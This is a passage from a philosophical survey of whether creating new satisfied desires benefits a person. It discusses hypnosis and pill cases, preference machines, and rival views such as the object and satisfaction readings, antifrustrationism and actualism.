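|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 |
| The wish to keep her ambition | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 | 6 |
| Both that wish and the ambition | 5 − 5 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 5 − 3 + 3 = 0 | 11 |

If neither erased desire counts, the pill gives 5 against 8, and a counter-desire as strong as the original wish is enough to produce a tie. Faith still does better with the tests than with the ordinary pill, but only because keeping her ambition satisfies a wish she still has. If such a wish matters only when someone acts against it, the tests would also give 5, and her wish to keep her ambition would make no difference.

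In the middle row, one erased desire counts and the other doesn't, and it is not obvious why. Perhaps the pill removes Faith's ambition slightly before her wish to keep it, so that she briefly has a frustrated wish. But a moment's frustration seems trivial compared with years of satisfaction as a pilot, and removing the desires in Zinke's order would avoid even that.

Conditional desires offer Yu a better defence, although the article uses them for a different problem. Faith may want to be an astronaut only if she still wants this when the time comes, in which case the pill cancels her ambition. Her wish to keep the ambition can't be conditional on her keeping it, because keeping it is what she wishes for. The pill could therefore frustrate this wish while only cancelling the ambition.

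Whether this is true of Faith depends on details the story leaves out. If she thinks going into space is worth doing whether or not she will later care about it, her ambition is more like one of Bykvist's ideals, and the last row fits better. The first row fits better if she wants to keep the ambition only for as long as she would mind losing it.

### Machines that make people want whatever is so

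Zinke also considers the most extreme case of preference change, a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will strongly want it to be even. A preference utilitarian who sees nothing wrong in principle with satisfying people by changing their preferences should want everyone to use the machine, and even has a duty to plug other people in.

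Zinke finds this counterintuitive, even if the machine can only alter the content of existing preferences, not add new ones. She suggests that preference utilitarians might satisfy people's existing preferences wherever possible and change them only when they can't be satisfied. This rule would permit Ann's parents to interest her in painting but forbid the hypnotist from interfering with Nora. But Zinke doubts that preference satisfaction alone can justify the rule. The natural reasons for it concern people's autonomy or their authorship of their own preferences.

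Counting erased desires as frustrated doesn't rule out the machine either, since it could make up for them by creating enough new ones.

Forrester describes a similar device in *The Desire Machine* (2024). Minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens, and she then returns to the real world. She approves of whatever she finds there, so she has no reason to change anything and sinks into lethargy. Forrester thinks this would clearly be bad for her. But unlike someone in a machine that supplies illusory experiences, she really gets what she wants, so the desire theory implies that she should have the operation.

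Forrester explains how a desire theorist can reach this position. A theorist who judged a change by the desires a person had beforehand would condemn nearly every change, including growing up, so the theorist judges it by the desires the person has afterwards. It then seems sensible to favour new desires that are easier to satisfy, such as a desire to take up woodworking rather than one to go to Mars, but the easiest desires to satisfy are those that the world already satisfies.

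### Coherent desires and fitting desires

A desire theorist might try to block the machine by requiring a person's desires to be coherent. Forrester lists several plausible rules of this kind. A person shouldn't want both *p* and not-*p*, or want what she knows is impossible. If she wants *p* and *q*, she should want both together. She should want the means to her ends, and she shouldn't want something while wishing she didn't.

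Someone who leaves the machine seems to pass these tests easily. She wants everything that is a fact, and facts don't contradict each other, so her desires don't either. She has nothing left to achieve, so she needs no means. Her meta-preferences also fit her new desires, because one of the facts she wants is that she has those desires.

The desire theorist can reply that a change is rational only if the new desires are a coherent extension of the old ones, and that the machine changes too much at once. Forrester has three objections:

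- When we make our beliefs coherent, observation keeps them tied to the world, but it is unclear what would do this for desires. Dorsey has suggested using people's judgements about the quality of lives they have actually lived. Someone who had used the machine would judge her life to be excellent, though, and each person has only one life to judge.
- Coherence is the wrong test of whether a change is appropriate. An adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet nothing has gone wrong. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent but would be better off with some, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with the rest of what he wanted.
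- Even if coherence showed that a person shouldn't enter the machine, it wouldn't show that she would be worse off inside it. Forrester thinks that what a person should do for her own sake can't come apart from what is good for her.

A defender of coherence could answer the point about childhood by saying that we grow up in small steps, each of which makes sense given the one before. But a slower machine could also work in small steps, adjusting one desire a month. If coherence requires only small steps, the slower machine might meet that requirement, and its user would end up in the same condition as the user of the faster one.

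Forrester's own solution is that desires can be fitting or unfitting, just as fear is fitting when its object could harm you. A desire represents its object as good, so it is more fitting the more desirable the object is. The benefit of satisfying a desire is then *f* × *s*, where *s* is the desire's strength and *f* is a number from 0 to 1 for how fitting it is. Many of the machine's desires would be unfitting, including desires for every injustice that occurs, so satisfying them would contribute little.

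Desires that fit poorly can still outweigh fitting ones if there are enough of them. Suppose a person's satisfied desires have a total strength of 100 and an average fit of 0.9, which gives 90. The machine might replace them with desires of total strength 1,000 and average fit 0.05, which gives 50. But if it created twice as many, they would give 100, and she should enter. A defender of fittingness would have to give the worst desires a weight of zero or less to prevent this, whereas Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting desire may still bring some benefit. The machine would also produce many desires that are entirely fitting, such as wanting one's friends to have the good luck they in fact have.

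The solution also needs the right standard of fittingness. *Desire's Own Reasons* argues that a desire is correct if getting its object would satisfy the person, not merely the desire. Someone who wants an ice cream, gets it and feels let down has satisfied her desire but isn't satisfied herself. This standard explains why we often lose desires that keep disappointing us. But it wouldn't keep anyone out of the machine if the machine made people pleased with everything they encountered. Second-order desires would be no better a standard, since the machine supplies those too.

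Forrester needs a standard that is partly independent of the person's own reactions, and the paper accepts that this means giving up a purely subjective theory of welfare. The departure is limited, because nothing benefits a person unless she wants it, and what is fitting to want can vary. Dog food, for example, is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. But a person's wants no longer settle what is good for her, so she might get exactly what she wants and still do badly because she wants the wrong things. The theory also has to explain what makes something desirable for her without saying that it would be good for her, since her good is what the theory is supposed to explain.

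Even if we accept this drawback, fittingness does little to protect Nora. It is reasonable to want to own a medieval epic, so her desire for *The Song of Roland* would count at close to full strength. A hypnotist would benefit her much less by making her crave blank walls, but he could still make her better off by making her want a good book.

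## Whether value lies in the thing wanted or in the satisfied want

The hypnotist can benefit Nora by making her want a good book only if a new satisfied desire leaves her better off than she would have been without the desire. Rawls argued that people who believe new satisfied desires have this effect must take a disturbing view of what a person is. His argument is in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams.

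### Bare persons

Rawls was discussing a way of comparing different people's well-being that he took from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Let *x* stand for the goods a person has, and *y* for everything about her that affects how satisfied she is, including her desires, abilities and character. All citizens accept a function *u*(*x*, *y*) that gives her overall satisfaction. This function provides the common scale that Nora's Monday and Tuesday functions lacked. If *u* gives 10 to a cellist with a cello and 20 to a lover of epics with a copy of *The Song of Roland*, everyone, including Nora while she is still a cellist, agrees that it is better to be the second person.

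A citizen who wants a higher score can get more goods or change what she wants. Rawls says that such citizens share a "highest-order preference", which guides them in revising all their other aims. This meta-preference overrides every other. If Nora were such a citizen, her wish to remain a cellist would be one more entry in *y*, which she would be ready to drop to raise her score.

Rawls called people like this "bare persons". He contrasted them with a society in which one group loves contemplating nature and another loves risk and competition. Each group judges the other's way of life by its own aims and finds it distasteful, so the two share no ranking of whole lives. Arrow was also uneasy, writing that reducing a person to a list of qualities seemed to deny her individuality, though he admitted that he couldn't express the worry well.

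A desire theorist can answer part of this as Heathwood does about the Brand-New Life, by saying that Nora might be better off as a reader even if she doesn't have to want to become one. But this implies that loyal people sacrifice their own good whenever they turn down a more satisfying set of loyalties. Few people who love their friends think they sacrifice anything by not swapping them for others.

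### The wants a person actually has

Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that Rawls had relied on a doubtful reading of the idea that satisfaction is good. Rawls took it to mean that having as many satisfied desires as possible would be good for someone. Barry found it more plausible that the good lies in satisfying the wants a person actually has.

Barry mentions a film, *O God, You Devil*, in which a failed songwriter makes a pact with the Devil to become a success. The Devil puts him in the body of a rock star, and somebody else takes over his old life, including his house and his wife. The songwriter complains that he didn't get what he bargained for, and Barry agrees. The songwriter wanted his own songs to be hits and everything else to stay the same. The rock star's life may well be full of satisfied wants, but it doesn't give the songwriter what he asked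 for.

Barry compared his view to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Similarly, we might be in favour of satisfying desires but neutral about creating satisfied ones.

In a response to Barry, *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), the political philosopher Robert Goodin also finds it unattractive to maximise want-satisfaction as such. Doing so seems to give wants moral claims of their own, apart from the people who have them. Preference utilitarians should care about how those people's lives go. Goodin notes that maximising average instead of total utility could also keep additional people from outweighing existing ones, but he considers this more arbitrary than Barry's solution. Averaging wouldn't rule out the hypnotist's intervention in any case. If five of Nora's ten desires are satisfied and he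 adds an eleventh that is satisfied too, the satisfied share rises from 50 to about 55 per cent.

Goodin is right that people matter and wants have no claims of their own. This also reveals a weakness in Barry's comparison. Before a child is conceived, there is nobody whose life can go better or worse. But Nora already exists on Monday, and a new desire might improve her life. We could therefore be neutral about creating happy people and still think that giving existing people new satisfied desires benefits them.

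### The rainforest and the wish to save it

Barry's reply raises the question of what is valuable when someone gets what she wants. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, distinguish two answers. On the *satisfaction reading*, the valuable thing is that people's preferences are satisfied. On the *object reading*, it is whatever they prefer, which has value because they prefer it. Suppose we want a rainforest to survive for its own sake. On the first reading, it is valuable that we get our wish, and on the second, it is valuable that the forest survives. As long as we have the wish, it is satisfied if and only if the forest survives. But the forest could also survive after we stopped caring about it.

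Österberg defends the satisfaction reading and Rabinowicz the object reading, and they connect each with a different moral attitude. A benevolent spectator wishes other people well without necessarily wanting what they want, so he values their satisfaction. A participant puts herself in other people's place and takes over their preferences, so what they want comes to seem valuable to her. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt the connection between the spectator's attitude and the satisfaction reading. If detachment makes the spectator stop caring about rainforests, they see no reason for him to keep caring whether people who love rainforests get their way.

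Rabinowicz's shorter article in Swedish, *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996), gives several arguments for the object reading. In one of them, he imagines wanting to understand the theory of relativity simply out of curiosity, with nobody else affected. A moral theory should then value what he is trying to achieve, namely understanding the theory. On the satisfaction reading, only the fulfilment of his wish has value, and he may not care about that at all.

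Another argument adapts Joseph Butler's eighteenth-century criticism of hedonism. If our only preference were that our preferences be satisfied, there would be nothing to satisfy. The satisfaction reading therefore requires people to care about other things, such as music and forests, even though on that reading these things aren't valuable in themselves. Rawls's bare persons have a similar difficulty. They can raise their scores only by coming to care about something, but they would drop it as soon as they could get a higher score by caring about something else.

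### Kate and the red tree

Fehige has a case that separates the two readings more sharply. In it, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and then give Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Fehige asks whether we have really done her a favour.

On the satisfaction reading, a pill that makes someone want a red tree to be red seems to do some good, because it adds a satisfied wish. On the object reading, the valuable thing is the tree's being red, and the tree was red before the pill.

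Whether the pill adds value on the object reading depends on which of Kate's wishes we use. Rabinowicz uses people's actual preferences to judge all outcomes, including those in which they would have had other preferences. So if we now want the rainforest to survive even in a future where nobody cares about it, its survival has value in that future too. He argues that something with intrinsic value should keep it whatever the circumstances, and that if we had to adopt every preference people might have had, so many would conflict that they might cancel out.

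But the object reading doesn't have to work this way. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) treats the two readings as theories of what is good for a person. He calls the satisfaction reading the "combo view" because it values the combination of a desire and its object. He points out that the two views can agree completely about how well off anyone is, since each satisfied desire can add the same amount on either view. If we go by the wishes Kate has in each outcome, the red tree is good for her if she has taken the pill and does nothing for her otherwise.

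Suppose a satisfied wish about the tree is worth 1, and ignore what Kate thinks of the pill itself:

| How we judge the outcomes | Red tree, no pill | Red tree and pill | Added by the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction reading | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Object reading, using her wishes in each outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Object reading, using her actual wishes, if she takes the pill | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Object reading, using her actual wishes, if she doesn't take it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

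So to show that the pill does Kate no good, we have to locate the value in the tree and also judge both outcomes by the same wishes. But then, oddly, painting the tree was worthwhile if we later drug Kate and pointless otherwise.

The thesis *Changing preferences* argues that such cases give preference utilitarians good reason to adopt the satisfaction reading. It holds that the object reading goes together with theories that have implausible implications when people's preferences change.

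### Whether the object reading is still about welfare

Even if Rabinowicz's version gives the right answer about Kate, that answer may not be about what is good for her. Sen and Williams describe utilitarianism as combining three ideas: that the value of a state of affairs depends only on people's welfare, that we should add up the welfare of different people, and that we should choose acts by their consequences. McNaughton and Garrard argue that the object reading gives up the first idea. On this reading, our preferences determine what is valuable, but neither the preferences nor their satisfaction is part of what is valuable. If we preferred a world with no sentient beings, that world could be valuable even though it contained nobody whose life could go well.

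The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö had made a similar objection. He thought that the object reading was an objective list theory, which names certain things as valuable in themselves, combined with the claim that our preferences are the source of their value. Rabinowicz and Österberg replied that they doubted we can draw a sharp line between a theory of which things are valuable and a theory of what value is. McNaughton and Garrard don't think this helps, because preferences play different roles in the two readings wherever the line is drawn. On the satisfaction reading, preferences are what we have to satisfy in any world, while on the object reading, the preferences of this world determine what is valuable in all worlds.

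Rabinowicz concedes much of this in his article. On the object reading, he says, things like equality, the diversity of species and beautiful landscapes in deserted places can be valuable without being valuable for anyone. He thinks this brings the theory closer to common sense, though further from what people usually expect of utilitarianism. That may be acceptable in a general theory of value, but the object reading is less useful for deciding whether Kate or Nora has benefited. Concluding that the pill adds no value to the world doesn't settle whether Kate's own life goes better.

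Van Roojen (1996) agrees that the actualist version isn't really utilitarian but shows how an object reading could still be about welfare. We could hold that the things a person wants, under suitable conditions, make up her good. Someone who cared about her would then want those things for her sake. Van Roojen compares this to John Stuart Mill's suggestion that virtue can be part of the happiness of people who desire it.

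On this version, actual preferences naturally lose their priority, because if people had wanted other things, a benevolent person would have wanted those things for them instead. But then the pill makes the red tree part of Kate's good, as in the second row of the table. The change that turns the object reading back into a theory of welfare also brings back the benefit Barry wanted to avoid.

### Proactive and reactive views

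Dietz, who described Nora's hypnotist, puts the disagreement in terms of welfare. On the *proactive view*, acquiring a new satisfied desire itself benefits a person. On the *reactive view*, we benefit people only by satisfying desires they already have. Both sides can agree that a new desire may have useful effects, as when a taste for running improves someone's health.

The proactive view fits many ordinary kindnesses. If you introduce a friend to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love, you seem to have done her some good. The view also explains why the life of someone who cares about almost nothing seems to lack something. But your friend probably already wanted to enjoy her weekends and her dinners, and the hobby also gives her pleasure and company. If she had no such wants and got no pleasure or company from the hobby, she would have only a new wish and a world that satisfies it. That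 is Kate's situation, and a benefit is much harder to see in it.

Another reason for the proactive view is symmetry. If the pill makes Kate wish that the tree were blue, and nobody will repaint it, she seems worse off. If a new frustrated desire harms her, we would expect a new satisfied desire to benefit her. But part of the harm may come from feeling frustrated. If Kate lives in Norway and wrongly believes the tree is blue, it is less clear that the wish harms her. A defender of the reactive view could also say that frustration is bad for us and satisfaction only prevents it, but she then has to explain why desires can make us worse off but not better off.

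A better argument concerns death, which is usually thought bad for someone because it deprives her of the good things she would otherwise have had. For a desire theorist, these must be satisfied desires, and a person with a long life ahead doesn't yet have most of the desires it will contain. A newborn wants milk and warmth but has no desires about her adult life, and a heartbroken lover may for the moment want nothing from the future. On the reactive view, they would lose little by dying, because the years ahead would mostly satisfy desires they have yet to form. This is very hard to believe about the newborn.

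A defender of the reactive view might distinguish between desires that someone sets out to create and desires that arise as a person grows up. But if a doctor saves the newborn's life, all the child's later desires depend on what the doctor did. Excluding them would mean that the doctor had barely benefited the child.

### How much Kate's case supports the reactive view

Kate's pill and Parfit's drug, which produces a new craving every morning, are the main cases for the reactive view. Both are persuasive, but Kate's may mislead us because her wish is about a distant tree that plays no part in her life. Suppose Karl has always wished, without taking a pill, that the same tree were red. If painting it doesn't benefit Karl either, the problem is what the wish is about, not how Kate acquired it. Many desire theorists think that a desire affects someone's welfare only if it is about her own life.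 Nora's longing meets this condition, since she wants to own and read the book herself.

The reactive view also fits the idea that we should change the world to match our desires, not our desires to match the world. With Kate, we painted the tree first and then changed her wish to match it. If we had instead given her the pill on Monday and painted the tree on Tuesday, we would have changed the world to fit her desire, as we are supposed to. But she would have ended up with the same wish and the same tree, and if we had planned both steps from the start, hardly anyone would think that the new order turned a useless plan into a favour. The direction of fit doesn't settle whether we should have given her the wish at all, which is what matters.

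The last main reason for the reactive view is that a person's good should depend on what she herself cares about. On the proactive view, a satisfied desire seems to be good for Nora whether or not she wants to have one, much as knowledge is good for her on an objective list theory. Van Weelden develops this point against the combo view with the example of Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the object reading, the meeting is good for her because she wants it. On the combo view, the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him is good for her, even if she is indifferent to that combination.

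We might reply that Evangeline also has a second-order desire for her desires to be satisfied. But explaining why satisfying that desire is good for her seems to require a third desire, and so on. Van Weelden concludes that the combo view is really an objective theory and that people who want a subjective one should adopt the object reading.

He is right that the two views give different explanations even if they agree on every case. He illustrates this with the absurd theory that things are good for us because Shatner wants us to have them. If Shatner happened to want each of us to get exactly what we want, this theory would agree with the desire theory about everyone's welfare.

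However, the same point limits how far subjectivity can support the reactive view, because the object reading can be proactive too. It can imply that Kate is better off with the pill, as in the second row of the table, because the red tree is good for her once she wants it. This explanation is subjective, since it depends on her own attitude, but it still implies that she has benefited from the pill.

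Many people who like subjective theories also accept David Hume's view that reason serves our desires and can't tell us what to want for its own sake. If Hume is right, Nora doesn't have to aim for a larger total of satisfaction if she doesn't already want one. She can reasonably refuse the hypnosis even if it would give her more of what she would then want. But this conclusion is about what she has reason to do, and it doesn't show that the hypnosis would leave her no better off.

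### The argument that all preferences are created

People who debate whether it is good to create new lives sometimes offer a quick argument for the proactive view. Someone might spend an evening with a loved one near some roses and remain fond of their scent for life. Surely we can help her by bringing her roses. If we couldn't help people by satisfying preferences that something had caused, we could never help anyone, because all preferences have causes.

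The next step in the argument is to suppose that creating the preference was neither good nor bad. Satisfying it is good, so creating and satisfying it must be good overall, and it shouldn't matter whether one person does both or two people do one each. If so, we can help someone by giving her a new preference and then satisfying it.

The first part of the argument shows convincingly that we can help someone by satisfying a preference even if something caused them to have it. It also seems right that the number of people involved makes no difference. The problem is the assumption that creating the preference is neutral.

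Suppose the woman's welfare is 0 without the fondness for roses, and that having the fondness but no roses would lower it to −5. Bringing her roses then helps her if it raises her welfare above −5. A defender of the reactive view can say that it raises it to 0. Creating the fondness then lowers her welfare by 5 and satisfying it raises her welfare by 5, so she ends up where she started. We could call creating the fondness neutral if we already assumed that someone would bring the roses, but then we couldn't count the roses as a further gain.

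Similarly, once you have promised to phone a friend, it is better to phone than not to, but it doesn't follow that you improve the world by making and keeping as many promises as you can. To get from the first part of the argument to the conclusion, we would need to add the proactive view itself as a premise, namely that a person with a satisfied preference is better off than she would have been without the preference.

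One reply is that if creating a preference is bad enough to cancel the good of satisfying it, then it may have been a mistake to bring even happy people into existence. Exact cancellation would make a perfectly satisfied life neutral, and since nobody gets everything they want, real lives would be worse than neutral. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only satisfied desires can be good for us. Someone who thinks that pleasure or friendship also benefits us can more easily avoid this conclusion, because those goods can make a life worth starting even if its satisfied desires add nothing.

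Nora's case shows why the missing premise matters. Whatever we think of how she came to want the book, we can grant that the hypnotist leaves her better off by giving it to her on Tuesday than by letting her go on longing for it. But to say that she gained from being made to want the book and then getting it, we have to compare her with the cellist who never wanted it. Pointing out that all preferences are created somehow doesn't help us make that comparison.

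## Theories on which creating a preference adds no welfare

A desire theorist who denies that the hypnotist has benefited Nora has to explain how a contented reader of *The Song of Roland* can be no better off than the cellist who never wanted a copy. Barry's idea is that we should favour satisfying desires but be neutral about creating satisfied ones, but this is an aim and still needs a theory to support it. Dietz tries several ways of developing such a theory and finds a serious problem with each, largely because the theory also has to fit two claims about the book that are hard to deny.

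### Two claims about the book

Suppose that on Tuesday Nora longs for the book but doesn't have it yet. Dietz thinks getting it would now benefit her, however bad the hypnosis was. She has a self-interested reason to buy a copy, and a friend who cares about her has a reason to buy her one. He calls the general claim *Post-Acquisition Benefit*: if a person has already acquired a desire for something, getting it benefits her.

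Now suppose Nora's brother finds out on Monday what the hypnotist is about to do and can't prevent it. This time the hypnotist has no copy of the poem, but a bookshop will deliver one on Tuesday if her brother orders it immediately. He seems to do her some good by ordering it, although she has no interest in the poem when he pays. This is an instance of *Bystander Benefit*, the claim that if someone knows a person will acquire a desire, and has no control over whether she does, he benefits her by bringing about what she will want.

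On the reactive view, we benefit others only by satisfying desires they already have, not by making them want what they can get. People who hold this view should find both claims plausible. By Tuesday Nora does want the book, and on Monday her brother can already treat this as fixed.

However, the two claims seem to imply that she gained from the hypnosis. Following Dietz, we can ignore the strength of desires and measure a person's lifetime welfare as the number of her satisfied desires minus the number of her frustrated ones. If we also leave out the cello, only the wish for the book matters. Nora's welfare is then 0 if the hypnotist leaves her alone, −1 if he hypnotises her and she doesn't get the book, and +1 if he hypnotises her and she does. So on Tuesday the book is worth 2 to her, but getting it also leaves her better off than she would have been without the hypnosis.

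More generally, let *n* be her welfare if he leaves her alone, *h* her welfare with the longing but no book, and *b* her welfare with both. Post-Acquisition Benefit requires *b* > *h*, and the reactive view requires *b* ≤ *n*. If each outcome has one fixed welfare value, then *h* < *b* ≤ *n*. The longing must therefore harm her until she gets the book, and the book can at most undo that harm. A theorist who rejects this has to let the values vary with what actually happens, the date, or the person making the judgement.

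### Satisfaction that only cancels a debt

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, accepts that satisfaction can only undo a harm. He argues that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal, and calls this *antifrustrationism*. Dietz explains it with Peter Singer's comparison of creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit. For Nora, *n* = 0, *h* = −1 and *b* = 0. The book benefits her on Tuesday, her brother benefits her by ordering it, and she gains nothing from the hypnosis and the book together.

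The drawback is the pessimism that came up in the case of the roses, since even one frustrated desire makes a life worse than never having been born. Fehige and David Benatar, a philosopher known for his pessimism, both accept this. But as Dietz points out, people are usually drawn to the reactive view by concerns about autonomy, or by the thought that it is backwards to fit our desires to the world. Neither has much to do with pessimism about life. They may find the view less appealing if they have to become pessimists to keep it.

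We could avoid most of the pessimism by treating only imposed preferences as debts. Satisfying Nora's wish to play the cello would then add to her welfare, while satisfying her longing for the book could at best bring her back to 0. This mixed theory fits both claims about the book and implies that the hypnotist cannot benefit her by creating the longing. But it gives up the general reactive view, because a new desire that she acquired in some acceptable way would still make her better off if satisfied. It also implies that owning the book can at best bring her back to 0 even after she has spent ten years learning Old French to read it.

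Dietz also doubts that antifrustrationism is as subjective as people who like the reactive view would want. Hedonists think that pleasure is good for us whether or not we care about it, and someone who thought that only pain mattered would likewise think it bad for us whether or not we cared about it. Antifrustrationism seems to treat frustration as bad in the same way. A defender could use the distinction between the object and satisfaction readings to reply that being without the book is bad for Nora because she wants it. This ties the harm to Nora's own attitude without changing any of the scores.

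St. Jules raises a different problem in the forum post *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction*. Alice adopts a boy called Bobby after his parents die. She loves him and thinks his life is good, but for his sake she wishes his parents had lived, even though she would then never have met him. Under antifrustrationism, her concern for Bobby has a negative score if she adopts him, because it is partly frustrated. The score is 0 if his parents survive or if he dies with them, because she then never acquires the concern. Judged by this concern alone, his death would be better than his adoption, but Alice would say the opposite.

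An antifrustrationist can answer that the scores measure Alice's welfare, and that she avoids a sorrow if she never comes to love Bobby. People sometimes want things worse for themselves. Still, this answer makes the theory less attractive to anyone who adopted the reactive view in order to follow people's own wishes.

### Judging by the desires she actually has

*Actualism* is the actual-world approach that Heathwood rejected in the case of the Brand-New Life, on which a person's actual desires determine how well off she is in every possible outcome. Barry's talk of the wants a person actually has suggests it. Nora's scores then depend on what the hypnotist in fact does:

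| Outcome | Score if he actually hypnotises her | Score if he actually leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| No hypnosis, no book | −1 | 0 |
| No hypnosis, book | +1 | 0 |
| Hypnosis, no book | −1 | 0 |
| Hypnosis, book | +1 | 0 |

If he leaves her alone, she never has the longing, so it counts in no outcome, and hypnotising her and giving her the book would not have benefited her. If he does hypnotise her, the longing counts in every outcome, even those where she would never have had it. Getting the book then raises her score from −1 to +1, which fits both Post-Acquisition Benefit and Bystander Benefit. But Dietz explains that the hypnosis itself makes no difference, because she would also have scored +1 if someone had given her the book without hypnotising her.

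This seems to give Barry what he wanted, but only because it compares two outcomes in which Nora gets the book. If the hypnotist had left her alone, he would probably have kept his copy, and her score would have been −1. An actualist would then have to say that she is better off than if he had never interfered. Dietz makes a related complaint about the hypnotist's position on Monday. At that point, Nora will receive a benefit if he creates the desire and won't if he doesn't, which hardly seems in the spirit of the reactive view.

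Actualism also has implausible implications about lives a person doesn't lead. According to the first column of scores, Nora would have benefited from owning the book even if she had never wanted it. Dietz credits Eden Lin with a more dramatic version of the objection, on which a person could count as well off in a life where all her desires were frustrated, as long as that life contained what she wants in her actual one. Suppose that if Nora had grown up by the sea, she would have hated music and spent her life stuck in an orchestra, longing to sail. Because the actual Nora wants to play the cello, an actualist may have to call this a good life for her.

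The last column is no better. Suppose the hypnotist had planned to give Nora a craving that nothing could satisfy, but changed his mind. She never has the craving, so an actualist can't say that he spared her any frustration.

### Judging by the desires she has now

Another way to exclude the longing is to count only the desires a person has when we make the judgement. On one version, which Heathwood calls *Life Preferentism*, one life is better for someone than another if and only if she now prefers it, or would now prefer it under ideal conditions.

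On Monday, before Nora has the longing, it is false that satisfying it will increase her lifetime welfare, but on Tuesday this becomes true. The view therefore fits Post-Acquisition Benefit. It also implies that, at the time the hypnotist acts, he isn't benefiting her. But it conflicts with Bystander Benefit, because her brother has to order the book on Monday, before she wants it.

The same feature causes trouble with saving money. Suppose that at twenty-five you know you will want money at seventy, but you don't care about this at all. Saving still seems good for you, yet the wants that would make it good don't count until you have them. Life Preferentism also makes self-sacrifice hard to explain. If a father gives up a career he loves to look after a sick child, he presumably wants that life more than the alternative, so the theory implies that it is the better life *for him*. Finally,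 Dietz finds it implausible that a judgement about a whole life could be false one day and true the next when all the facts about the life are the same.

Choo's 2025 theory also makes timing important, but doesn't give special authority to the date of the judgement. If you want the money at seventy and have it then, it benefits you. That solves the problem with saving, but it also implies that the book benefits Nora, who has it while she wants it. The theory gives no reason to discount her longing because someone created it.

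### Leaving out desires that depend on the choice

The hypnotist and Nora's brother both act on Monday, before she has the longing, but only the hypnotist can determine whether she acquires it. Dietz uses this difference to formulate *choice-relative desire satisfactionism*. On this view, satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the perspective of a given evaluator at a given time, only if whether the person has the desire doesn't depend on what the evaluator does at that time.

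From the hypnotist's perspective on Monday, the longing doesn't count, so he can't benefit Nora by creating and satisfying it. By Tuesday, he can no longer affect whether she has acquired it, so it counts, and he benefits her by giving her the book. Her brother never had any control over the longing, so from his perspective it counts from the start.

Dietz thinks something like this is needed to combine the reactive view with both claims about the book, at least for those who reject antifrustrationism. But he doesn't think it succeeds. It is odd for a person's welfare to depend on who is evaluating it and when. Close friends usually have more influence over what we want than strangers do, so a friend and a stranger could agree on every fact about a man's life but disagree about whether he is doing well, and both be right.

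The view also still implies that the hypnosis can be a benefit. Nora's brother has to count the longing, so from his perspective the hypnotist is making her better off. The same is true from the hypnotist's perspective when he looks back on Tuesday. Worse, Nora has no control over whether he hypnotises her, so the longing counts from her perspective too. Even on Monday, she should regard the hypnosis as a benefit, while the hypnotist should not. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism, and it conflicts with the concern for autonomy that made the reactive view attractive.

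The result is even stranger when a doctor can save a newborn's life. The child's later desires don't count from the doctor's perspective, but a visitor in the corridor who can't help should count them all. The doctor therefore has less reason to save the child for the child's sake than the visitor would expect.

A defender also has to decide whether the frustration of created desires counts against welfare. If it doesn't, he must accept that the hypnotist does no harm by giving Nora a craving that nothing can satisfy. If their frustration counts but their satisfaction doesn't, introducing a friend to a hobby harms her if the hobby disappoints her even once, unless it also helps satisfy desires she already had. That would bring back much of the pessimism of antifrustrationism.

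The theories give these verdicts on Nora's case, again leaving out the cello and her meta-preferences:

| Theory | Do the hypnosis and the book together benefit her? | Does the book benefit her on Tuesday? | Does her brother benefit her by ordering it on Monday? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard desire theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | We can benefit people by giving them desires for whatever is already so |
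| Antifrustrationism | No | Yes | Yes | A perfectly satisfied life is no better than no life |
| Actualism, if he hypnotises her | Only if she would otherwise have had no book | Yes | Yes | A life full of frustrated desires can count as good |
| Present desires only | No on Monday, yes on Tuesday | Yes | No | Saving for future wants doesn't count as a benefit beforehand |
| Choice-relative view | No for the hypnotist on Monday, yes for him on Tuesday and for Nora and her brother on both days | Yes | Yes, from his perspective | Welfare varies with the evaluator |

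Excluding Nora's longing because hypnosis caused it would conflict with Post-Acquisition Benefit. Counting only desires that would survive informed reflection would exclude it only if she would lose it on reflection, and nothing in the case suggests that she would.

### Moving the objection from welfare to reasons

Dorsey avoids these problems by making a claim about reasons instead of welfare. As Dietz notes, it is not odd for the hypnotist to have a reason to satisfy Nora's longing on Tuesday but no reason to create it on Monday, because we already think of reasons as belonging to particular people at particular times.

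But Dorsey has to accept that someone can have reason, for his own sake, to choose what leaves him worse off. He defends this with a case he adapts from the philosopher Richard Arneson. An athlete can pursue his Olympic dreams with mixed success, or he can take a pill that will make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he will easily achieve. Dorsey thinks it would be a terrible tragedy for the athlete to be content with shuffleboard, even if his welfare would be higher.

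Dietz agrees that the athlete shouldn't take the pill, but argues that anyone who finds taking it tragic will also think it makes him worse off. If so, the case doesn't support the claim that what is good for a person can differ from what he should do for his own sake.

This diagnosis may be premature, though. If a brilliant surgeon retired at forty to play shuffleboard and loved every day of it, we might think her retirement a terrible waste without thinking she was worse off. Perhaps we react to the athlete the same way.

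Even if the reactive view fails as a theory of welfare, there may be other reasons against changing people's desires. Dietz suggests that the athlete may have reason to be true to himself, and that other people may have reason to respect his autonomy. But large enough gains in welfare would outweigh these reasons, and they have little force when the change would affect no existing desire. Dietz concedes that, on the proactive view, one ought to give Nora a fondness for old maps if she had no objection to acquiring it and would lose nothing by it.

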